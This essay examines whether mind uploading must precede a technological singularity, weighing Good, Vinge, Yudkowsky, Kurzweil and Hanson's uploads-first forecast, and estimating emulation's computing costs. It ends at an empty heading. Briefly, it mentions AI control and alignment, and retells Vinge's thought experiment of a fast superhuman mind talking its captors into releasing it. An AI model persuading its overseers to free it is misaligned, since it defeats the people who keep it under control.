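# Is Mind Uploading a Precondition for a Technological Singularity? The Arguments and the Influence of Science Fiction

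## What "singularity", "uploading" and "precondition" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for making a computer version of a particular person's mind from a detailed record of their brain. People often expect uploading to come first and the singularity to follow. In a looser version of this idea, the singularity is the moment when people move into computers.

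Reference works and journalism mention mind uploading and the singularity together, usually without explaining how they connect. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological singularity* lists a future in which humans can upload their consciousness as one view of the singularity. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* refers the reader to its "Upload" entry when it mentions intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence instead of building a separate AI. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* mocked people who "chirp about mind uploading" and named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as leading spokesman for "the life-everlasting version of the singularity". None of these passages argues that uploading has to come first. Two people could agree on every fact about brains and computers and still disagree about whether it does, because they mean different things by "singularity", "uploading"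 or "precondition".

### Four senses of "singularity"

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before the name "singularity" caught on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth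 century. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this passage as the subject's basic argument, and notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that people now often use "singularity" simply to mean the intelligence explosion.

Good's argument applies to any machine that can design better machines, whether it is an upload or a program that doesn't resemble a brain. He did write that designers would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both", and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. But needing to learn general principles from brains is different from needing to copy one person's brain, though the two are easy to confuse.

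The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more interested in how the change would affect human foresight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that minds running such experiments much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge quoted a recollection that John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity", but he thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would only get more technical riches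 than they could absorb.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and uploading was not among them. Something like it appears near the end of his essay, where he asks what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged". He presents this as a feature of the world after the singularity, the reverse of the usual order, in which uploading comes first.

A third sense concerns the pace of technology in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set it beside the other two in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one:

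- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so people who judge the future by the change they have lived through expect too little. In the strong form, the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions, AI included.
- Event horizon (Vinge's school): minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, nobody can predict a smarter mind without being as smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable.
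- Intelligence explosion (Good's school, and Yudkowsky's own): smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. In the strong form, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, on average, until the process runs into physical limits.

That last claim depends heavily on the number in it, which we can call *k*. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, and the series dies out after adding up to two improvements. If *k* stays above 1, the series keeps growing. Good overlooks this when he writes "unquestionably", since a machine could design a better one even if each further step is harder than the last.

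Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the strong event horizon claim that no such forecast is possible and the strong intelligence explosion claim that progress speeds up once machines do the thinking. The strong event horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three, since people who can't predict a good chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat a beginner. "Event horizon" is Yudkowsky's label and not a phrase from Vinge's 1993 essay, although Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* quotes a 1983 magazine piece in which Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole.

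Yudkowsky put Kurzweil in the accelerating-change school, which covers only half of Kurzweil's view. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil first defines the singularity by pace, as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Two pages later he calls it the "culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he defines the singularity as this merger, in which people will expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". He expects it around 2045.

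This fourth sense is the closest to uploading, and it probably causes some of the confusion. But uploading means scanning a brain and running the result elsewhere, while adding artificial neurons in the cloud to a living brain leaves the original brain in place, at least at first.

### What an upload would be

Most proposals for uploading rely on whole brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) divide the work into scanning, modelling and running. Using the scanning methods they consider most plausible, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections, and image each section finely enough to show the smallest structures that matter. Software would then turn the images into a model. It would trace each neuron from section to section, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), sort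 the cells into types, and estimate the numbers that describe how each part behaves. Finally, a computer would run the model with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment. The running program is the upload, also known as an emulation or "em".

Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the needed capabilities a little differently: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation with embodiment. Recording is the new item. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how they behave, so researchers also need measurements from living brains to set the model's parameters and check its output. Mapping at this level of detail still destroys the brain. Philosophers have discussed gentler methods, such as replacing neurons one at a time with tiny devices or scanning the brain without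 harming it, but Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, saw no technology on the horizon for a harmless scan of that detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom define "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". Suppose a system's state *x* changes with its input *I* according to *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own update rule *F*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f* once each state of one system is matched to a state of the other. An emulation must therefore reproduce the original's internal process as well as its outputs. A model of a brain would probably fail this strict test, because in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow until the two histories diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore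 suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A chatbot built from a dead relative's messages is a simulation in this sense and should not count as an upload, however moving its replies are.

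If the engineering works, an upload might still achieve three different things, which Sandberg and Bostrom list separately in their table of success criteria. It might work like the original brain, with the same skills, most of the same memories and the ability to do the person's job. It might be conscious, so that there is something it is like to be it. And it might be the same person, a continuation of the one who was scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom say that it is not obvious how these criteria relate, and they mostly confine themselves to brain function. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. A good technical forecast about emulation can therefore leave open whether the person would survive.

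To argue from function to consciousness, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with devices that behave exactly as the neurons did. The person acts as before and goes on reporting experiences. Their consciousness either vanishes when a single tiny part is replaced, fades while they sincerely insist that nothing has changed, or stays. Chalmers finds the first two possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that a full upload would be conscious. He openly assumes that a computer can reproduce what each neuron does. A philosopher who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can accept the fading, but must then hold that people could be badly wrong about their own experience.

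It is harder to show that an upload would be the same person as the original than to show that it would be conscious. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose brain survives the scan, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and so keeps the house and the friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is unclear why destroying BioDave would make DigiDave Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them, so DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave is gone. Many people find this unacceptable because it makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards the view that people could survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

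Everyday talk about uploading tends to assume an answer. A critical piece in The New Atlantis describes uploading as the idea that someone might "transfer" or "migrate" a mind to a new embodiment, as people migrate a file between computers. But migrating a file normally means copying it and deleting the original, so the comparison describes Dave's problem without solving it.

Only function matters for Good's intelligence explosion. If uploads could design better computers, the feedback would work just as well even if they weren't conscious and none of them was really Dave. Someone who hopes to live through the singularity as an upload also needs the upload to be conscious and to be the same person as the original.

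### Five claims that "precondition" can hide

Strictly, a precondition of an event is something without which the event cannot happen. In conversation, "uploading is a precondition for the singularity" can mean at least five different things, each of which must be tested differently.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Uploading is part of what "singularity" means. | If machines ran away in intelligence and nobody was ever uploaded, would that fail to count as a singularity? |
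| Uploading is causally necessary. | Is every route to runaway intelligence blocked unless someone uploads a mind? |
| Uploading will probably come first. | Which is likely to arrive earlier, a working human upload or superhuman AI? |
| People need uploading to take part. | Could someone with a biological brain keep up with what follows? |
| Uploading should come first, for safety. | Would a catastrophe be less likely if uploads arrived before superhuman AI? |

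None of the four senses of "singularity" includes uploading as part of its meaning. Kurzweil's merger comes nearest, but it works by extending a living brain. Someone could define the singularity to include uploading, but the claim that uploading is a precondition would then be true by definition and would not be a prediction. Yudkowsky similarly criticized definitions of the singularity that lack separate premises and conclusions.

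The economist Robin Hanson is a well-known defender of the claim about order. He worked out a scenario in which uploads arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. The claim is a forecast, so new evidence about either technology can make it more or less likely.

The claim about taking part starts from a worry about speed. Chalmers opens his essay on uploading by suggesting that people who want to match nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core altogether. *Substrate Independence 101*, an essay from the transhumanist institute IEET, says many supporters want uploading because they fear that self-modifying AI will set off an intelligence explosion before humans can join it. That fear makes sense only if the explosion can happen without uploads, so one of the main motives for wanting uploading counts against the idea that uploading is causally necessary.

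The debate over safety also assumes that AI could arrive before uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues report a hope that brain emulation could lead to AI systems built more like human minds, which might be easier to align with human values. Others think the attempt would backfire. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that emulations themselves might well be worth their risk, given the danger from AI, but objects that a powerful partial understanding of the brain would be useful to AI developers long before anyone completed an emulation. If a singularity were impossible without uploading, there would be no reason to urge that uploading come first.

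The most likely mistake is to argue for one of the weaker claims and then conclude that uploading is necessary. Suppose a gardener wants a wet lawn tomorrow. Heavy rain would be enough, and rain will probably come before anyone could water the lawn by hand, because the forecast gives a 90 percent chance of rain at dawn and the gardener never gets up before eight. Rain is still not necessary, because the gardener could use a hose.

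In this analogy, uploads are the rain, a singularity is the wet lawn and AI is the hose. Uploading is sufficient if a singularity follows whenever uploading happens, and necessary if a singularity never happens without it. Suppose someone showed that a large population of fast uploads would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and that uploads will probably arrive before comparable AI. That would be a good case that uploading will cause the singularity, but it wouldn't show that uploading is necessary. To defend necessity, someone has to consider futures in which nobody is ever uploaded and explain what stops every other route to a singularity.

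Most people who call uploading a precondition may mean only that a singularity without uploads is very unlikely, at least this century. That claim is reasonable to debate, but it depends on how well the other routes work, so a forecast for uploading alone cannot settle it.

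## The argument that uploads will arrive before artificial intelligence

The best-known forecast that compares the two technologies is more than thirty years old. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to upload themselves before anyone could build human-level AI. Most of the article describes the economy that would follow. The argument about order takes up a small part of it and rests on five premises:

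- Designing intelligence from scratch is very hard, perhaps one of the hardest design tasks people face.
- Computers will match the brain's raw power before anyone knows how to program human-level intelligence into them.
- Scientists can model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, without understanding how the whole brain works.
- Technicians can take a real brain apart and record every unit, its internal state and its connections.
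- Investors will pay for all this, because uploads will be productive workers.

Hanson's argument is conditional. He says only that the scenario "seems rather likely", and in a footnote he recommends the same financial preparations in case AI comes first. He also expects human-level AI to arrive eventually and end the upload era. He doesn't believe that a singularity needs uploads, so citing the article for that claim misrepresents his view.

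An upload needs three technologies: cheap computers, detailed brain scans, and models of how each type of brain cell handles signals. Uploads therefore arrive when the last of the three is ready. Human-level AI can come from any design that works, so it arrives when the first such design is ready. Uploads come first only if all three of their technologies are ready before any AI design works. That can happen only if every AI design is very hard to build, so the argument depends mostly on Hanson's first premise.

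### Designing a mind from scratch

In 1994 Hanson described that premise as his impression from nine years of AI research and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) supported it with a numerical estimate. As the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Book Review* (2016), Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way. If that pace held, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, while Hanson expected cheap emulations within perhaps a century.

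Alexander objected that Hanson held the two forecasts to different standards. Surveys of hundreds of AI researchers had given dates less than fifty years away, but Hanson set them aside in favour of his own conversations. For emulation, as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson consulted no neuroscientists and relied on a few enthusiastic futurists. Alexander also doubted that AI progress would stay steady, since a richer world would put more money and better tools into the field. Hanson answered that extra funding usually produces much less than a proportional increase in progress. Alexander found that the study behind this answer was about government spending on crop research.

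In the 1994 article, Hanson also considers only two ways to get a mind into a computer, writing one and copying one. Training is a third way. Engineers did not write the abilities of today's large language models line by line. They chose a general architecture and a learning rule, the abilities came from training on enormous amounts of text, and they still understand rather little of what goes on inside the models. Copying a brain was supposed to have the special advantage of not requiring people to understand the mind, but training can also produce a good deal of machine intelligence without that understanding. So Hanson could be right that a mind is too complicated for people to design and still be wrong that uploads will come first.

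The history of engineering doesn't favour copying nature either. Alexander pointed out that inventors built cars without imitating muscle fibres, and that the Wright brothers took inspiration from birds but didn't give their plane flapping wings.

Hanson's premise about hardware looks safer, but a model of a brain may need far more hardware than a clever program, because it has to spend computing power on imitating cells. Hanson noted that people in 1994 could do much more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could, which suggests that software goes on improving long after the hardware is good enough. He even thought that 1994 hardware might already suffice for a slow artificial contract lawyer. He assumed for illustration that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions per second. In *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder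 (2026) estimates that a single emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, AI chips that each perform roughly 10^15 simple operations per second. Those emulations might run up to five times faster than a living brain, but the estimate is still thousands of times Hanson's. If it is anywhere near right, and if a program can match people without imitating neurons, there will be a long period when computers can run human-level AI but can't affordably run an upload.

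### Porting a program that nobody understands

Hanson expects copying a brain to succeed where designing an intelligence fails, because copying requires less understanding. He compares copying a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. Suppose a company depends on a payroll program from 1985 whose author is dead. Its programmers could watch what the program does, guess the rules and write a new one, which is roughly how Hanson sees AI research. Or they could write an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like the 1985 machine, and run the old payroll program on it unchanged. They would have to know how the 1985 machine carries out each instruction, but they wouldn't need to know anything about payroll.

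In a brain, the small units correspond to the instructions. Hanson wants a "good enough" model of each kind of unit, a rule for how its state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. If technicians connect the models in the pattern they find in a real brain, the result should behave like that brain, even if it doesn't reproduce every detail. He argues that a good enough model must exist, because ordinary physics and chemistry are finite and local and because a brain keeps working despite small disturbances, but he concedes that it "may be hard to find".

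In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the journalist John Horgan asked how engineers could emulate brains that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees. People already understand a great deal about the eyes, ears and other organs that exchange signals with the brain, and have built working replacements for many of them. He said an emulation requires knowing how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the brain as a whole works.

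The porting comparison shows that it can be possible to copy a system without understanding all of it. But unlike neuroscientists, the payroll programmers have a manual for the old machine and can run the machine as often as they like to check their work. A conventional computer also keeps its program separate from its processor, whereas in a brain the synapses that carry signals also change as the person learns. Anyone who wants to copy a brain therefore has to know how it rewires itself.

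djbinder sees the most doubt in that last part. Researchers know a good deal about how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over hours and days, partly because sufficiently detailed imaging destroys the tissue, so they can't use it to watch a synapse change. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect these slow changes. An emulation that left them out might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. If it got them slightly wrong, it might resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with an altered temperament and a different way of learning.

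Hanson partly anticipates this. He says early uploads would probably go crazy if their makers got details such as hormones wrong. But his scenario also has uploads learning new trades and competing for jobs, which requires a model that can change after the scan.

The readout raises a similar problem. Technicians have to record each unit's state as well as its wiring. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but can't distinguish receptor proteins that look alike, though staining methods can identify some of them. The scan would destroy the brain, so a team that later discovered it had missed an important molecule couldn't go back. For this reason, djbinder thinks researchers would want to scan, emulate and test at least one whole mouse brain first. Although djbinder considers a human scan feasible, these difficulties could delay uploading long enough for artificial intelligence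 to arrive first.

Hanson wrote that "there should be big money to be made" from uploads, provided there is no AI to do the same work. The premise about investors therefore depends on the premise about design. Investors also have a reason not to fund emulation before the first upload works. Hanson calls it "an all-or-nothing tech" in a later blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, and a partial emulation earns nothing, whereas unfinished AI can already translate documents. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. djbinder thinks spending on that scale could bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much on it before AGI arrives.

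### Brain-inspired AI

The chief objection to Hanson's order accepts nearly all of this. Even if neuroscientists do learn to model the brain's units and scan whole brains, they will learn gradually, and for years they will know a lot about how brains learn and remember without being able to copy anyone. AI developers can use this partial knowledge immediately, because they don't need to reproduce a particular person's memories, can leave out whatever turns out not to matter, and can fill the gaps with ordinary engineering. An emulation, by contrast, has to be nearly complete before it is useful. Research toward uploads would therefore probably produce brain-inspired AI first, which is the worry behind the Effective Altruism Forum post that called emulation research harmful.

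Hanson's 1994 article suggests a reply. In its scenario, researchers understand the brain only at "the lowest levels of organization". They could have a perfect model of a synapse and be no closer to designing a mind, just as someone could know exactly how a transistor works and have no idea how to write a spreadsheet program. His later post adds a theory about why brains would be hard to imitate piecemeal. He expects brain software to be "a marvel of integration and abstraction", while people write software in separate modules, which are faster to build but also decay faster. If he is right, a developer couldn't easily extract one useful part of a brain and use it on its own.

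This reply works against the idea that AI developers will get a finished blueprint from brain science, but they may not need one. No computer could track every molecule in a brain, so the people building an emulation must learn which details affect memory and behaviour before they can decide well what to leave out. AI developers would want to know the same thing. Training also makes low-level knowledge more useful than the transistor comparison suggests. If neuroscientists found that synapses follow a better learning rule than the ones in today's artificial networks, developers could use it to train a more capable network without knowing how the trained network worked.

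How much the objection matters depends on what someone expects from ordinary AI research. If AI can reach human level without help from neuroscience, Hanson's order fails with or without the objection. The objection is most troublesome for someone who thinks that ordinary AI research will stall and that the missing ideas can be found in the brain, because that person should expect researchers to find those ideas before they create the first upload.

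### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson has stuck with the scenario, but his claims for it have varied considerably. In *The Age of Em* he expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 5 percent without that condition. He told Horgan that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one percent chance of happening. About three years after the book came out, he raised his 5 percent figure to 80 percent.

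Hanson had also changed his claim, so this is not clear evidence that he had become more confident that uploads would come first. He now predicted that at some point after emulations became as cheap as the median human worker, they would earn a significant share of world income, and that his book would be a useful guide to that world. That prediction could come true even if AI had been doing most mental work for decades. His main reason was that mental work is extremely varied, so emulations should still be the best choice for some of it whenever they appear. He thought it "pretty crazy" to expect a single team to invent AGI through one or a few key insights. He also said his scenario would stay relevant even if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income.

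Hanson has stayed far more sceptical than most people in the field that human-level AI will arrive soon. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he put it at least a century away. Later, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were making news, he gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and said he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within thirty years. He guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than systems based on large language models to reach human level first. In a 2023 post quoted in the critical reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a very fast-growing economy at some point in "the next few centuries", and left open whether emulations or some stranger kind of AI would run it. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution labels part of an interview with him "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years", which is sooner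 than 2150, though the wording is the podcast's. He was still presenting the emulation scenario in 2026, in a recorded talk called *The Age of EM*, and the brain emulation company Eon Systems lists him as an adviser.

Hanson's scepticism comes partly from experience. In 1983 he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, decided human-level AI must be close, and left graduate school for Silicon Valley to work on it. He now says such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and that people are bad at judging how much work remains. He prefers to judge progress by income. Human workers earn by far the most, followed by machines in general and then computers, with AI a distant last, and he says AI's share has risen very slowly.

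Income is a slow measure of AI progress, though, because if several firms sell similar AI, competition drives the price down, and AI could do a great deal of work while earning a small share of income. The false alarms are a good reason to distrust impressive demonstrations, but they don't support emulation, which has had far fewer of them. djbinder expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten, puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and sees "essentially no overlap" between the two sets of forecasts. On present evidence, AI looks much more likely to arrive before emulation than after it, although anyone who thinks AI progress is about to stop for a century could still reasonably side with Hanson.

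### Could only a copied brain think?

Even if Hanson were right that uploads will arrive first, uploading would be necessary for a singularity only if no other kind of machine could ever do the intellectual work. The arguments of two critics of AI, the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, might seem to support that stronger claim.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that running a program is therefore never enough for understanding.

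Even if Searle is right, the answers that come out of the Chinese room are still correct, and an intelligence explosion requires only correct answers.

Searle's argument also applies to uploads. Some critics proposed a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes the valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle thought a machine could understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied that a program could get those powers by copying the pattern of firing, so on his view an upload understands no more than a chatbot does.

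Penrose's argument is a more serious threat to AI, because it concerns what computers can do. Kurt Gödel had proved that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that can't be proved from those rules. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that such a statement is true, so they can't be following rules that a computer could run. He suggested that brains use a physical process, connected with quantum gravity, that no computer can reproduce. Most logicians reject the step from Gödel's theorem to human minds. To see that the statement is true, a mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and people can't be sure of that for whatever rules their own brains follow.

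Hanson dismissed Penrose's physics in a footnote as "extremely unlikely". His argument depends on a computer being able to model each small unit of the brain well enough. If Penrose is right, no such model exists, and a digital upload would fail at the same tasks as any other program. Engineers might one day build a new kind of device that uses the same physics as the brain, but they wouldn't have to copy a particular person.

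To show that uploading is necessary, someone would have to find a feature that intelligence requires, that a digital copy of a brain would keep, and that no other program could have. The best candidate is probably the brain's evolved organisation, which a good copy would preserve. But human brains share most of that organisation, so researchers who could reproduce it could build a generic brain model and educate it from infancy, without uploading anyone.

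## What would follow if uploads came first

Even if a singularity doesn't need uploads, uploads might be enough to start one. A new upload would be no cleverer than the original person, but because it would be a program, people could run it faster, copy it, or alter the copies.

### Running a mind faster

Hanson estimated how fast an upload might run on the molecular-scale mechanical computers that the engineer Eric Drexler had designed on paper. On his assumptions, a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain that ran about 260 times faster than a living one and used 16 watts. Hanson expected little demand for such speed at first, because most of an early upload's co-workers would be ordinary people and most of the machinery it managed would run at a human pace.

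Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity." He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, and thought the prisoner would surely find a way to talk them into opening the door. Strong superhumanity would require a better mind as well as a faster one. To show the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

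Speed alone would therefore give uploads only weak superhumanity. But people can do research, which a dog can't do at any speed, so fast uploads could work on designing a strongly superhuman mind. If they succeeded, the singularity would follow.

How much uploads would speed up research depends on how much of research is thinking. A year-long project might involve ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for experiments and for a factory to make a test chip. An upload running 100 times faster than a human would finish the thinking in three days but would still wait two months. The whole project would go less than six times as fast, and even a much faster upload could not raise that above six.

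### Copying trained workers

Hanson thought copying would change the world more than speed would. A human lawyer needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, while a copy of an uploaded lawyer could start work as soon as somebody pays for the hardware.

His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. An investor offers to lend a copy of her the money to buy its own computer. The copy would start with a debt and no possessions, but it could earn a lawyer's wages, so she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living.

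Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an uploaded lawyer is deciding whether to allow copies of herself. Each copy costs $10,000 a year in hardware, power and loan payments, and she thinks another $5,000 would make its life worthwhile. Each copy competes with the lawyers already working, but she has no reason to stop agreeing to more until pay has fallen to about $15,000. If a few capable uploads reason this way, wages fall to roughly what the most willing of them will accept. By then, copies of one person may hold a large share of the jobs in contract law.

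Wages would fall in other trades too, because investors could pay to train one upload and then sell its copies, much as companies sell software. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack good bodies. He also thought a group of identical minds might do badly at work that depends on originality.

Total output would rise while wages fell. People who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer, but those who depended on wages would lose their living. Hanson wanted governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers if necessary, though he admitted that political systems often fail to make such deals.

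In *The Age of Em* Hanson went further and assumed an upload economy that doubles every month and so grows 4,096-fold in a year. In a critical 2016 review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quoted the two arguments behind this figure. One starts from 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. An economy that can copy both its machines and its workers could then grow at about that rate. The other argument is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones, so another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month.

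Caplan called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He pointed to zoning laws, scarce natural resources and a shortage of good locations. He added that if uploads were bad at any crucial task, the whole economy would have to wait for humans to do it. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled today's growth rate.

The historical argument is very weak, since it predicts a third jump from only two earlier ones. The printer argument leaves out the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply the printer, any of which could limit how fast everything else grows. Still, Caplan gives no particular reason why growth would stop at double the present rate. Workers who can be copied would remove one of the oldest limits on growth. An economy that doubled every two years would fall far short of Hanson's figure but would still grow faster than any in history.

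### How much research uploads could do

An intelligence explosion depends on research more than on total output. Uploads supply a number of researcher-years per calendar year equal to the number of copies multiplied by their speed, where a researcher-year is one year of an upload's life, including sleep and holidays. If a company uploads one good chip designer, makes 10,000 copies and runs each 100 times faster than a biological human, it gets a million researcher-years every calendar year. That much skilled work could plausibly start an intelligence explosion, even after allowing for slow experiments.

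The sum changes greatly with realistic computing requirements. In *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, djbinder estimates that each upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, with a central figure of 20,000. At that figure, 10,000 copies would need 200 million chips. Using the *AI 2027* forecast, djbinder puts the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2026 at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s.

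This kind of hardware also can't run the brain at a hundred times normal speed. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish its part of a step before any chip can begin the next. At ten times normal speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. djbinder therefore puts the limit at about five times normal speed.

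| Chips per upload | Uploads on 1% of the world's AI chips | Researcher-years per year from that 1% | Researcher-years per year from all the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 50 | 5,000 |

One percent of the world's AI chips would buy about as much research as a middling university department does.

The price also undermines Hanson's economics. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The upload thinks at five times normal speed, so each hour of its thought costs $8,000. djbinder compares this with about $200 an hour for a senior human expert. At $8,000 an hour, the lawyer's copy could never repay its loan, so nobody would make it, and wages wouldn't fall. Hanson's upload economy can't begin until an hour of upload thought becomes 40 to 200 times cheaper.

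Much of djbinder's estimate builds on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, and comparing the two suggests that djbinder's estimate is, if anything, too low. Both use 86 billion neurons. djbinder counts 170 trillion synapses, while Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates from 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The best measurement, 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Most of the chips hold the state of every synapse in memory, so at 1,000 trillion synapses an upload would need about six times as many chips as djbinder estimates.

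djbinder also assumes that neurons fire about once a second. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical averages of 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, and 10 to 20 or more in some neurons during a task. Faster firing would add little to the chip count, since memory is the bottleneck, but it might use up some of the fivefold speed.

The largest reduction in computation comes from updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, instead of 10,000 times a second. Without this method, djbinder's estimate rises to between 400,000 and a million chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect the method to save a lot of computation, but warn that it saves less in large, densely connected, highly active networks and that most simulation software doesn't yet support it. The low estimate of 10,000 chips also depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model.

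No simulation has come close to the speed djbinder assumes for uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 older graphics chips. djbinder's uploads would have to run more than 300 times faster than that, with more detailed neurons and over three times as many synapses, and they would also have to form new memories. The two models whose requirements Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in detail can't do that, so djbinder doubles the computer memory for each synapse to allow for it.

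A cruder brain model might be good enough, which would lower the cost. Estimates of the computing power needed in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. But even the roadmap's smallest memory requirement, 5 × 10^15 bits, would fill nearly 8,000 H100 GPUs.

Hardware will improve. Zanichelli and colleagues note that El Capitan, one of the most powerful supercomputers of the 2020s, has 540 times as much memory as Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, a doubling roughly every two years. If the price of memory fell at the same pace, an hour of upload thought would become 40 to 200 times cheaper in 12 to 17 years. This is only a rough guide, because it compares the two machines' memory sizes, not their prices. The first uploads would probably be too few and too slow to start a singularity, but much cheaper uploads might be enough.

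### Selecting and altering copies

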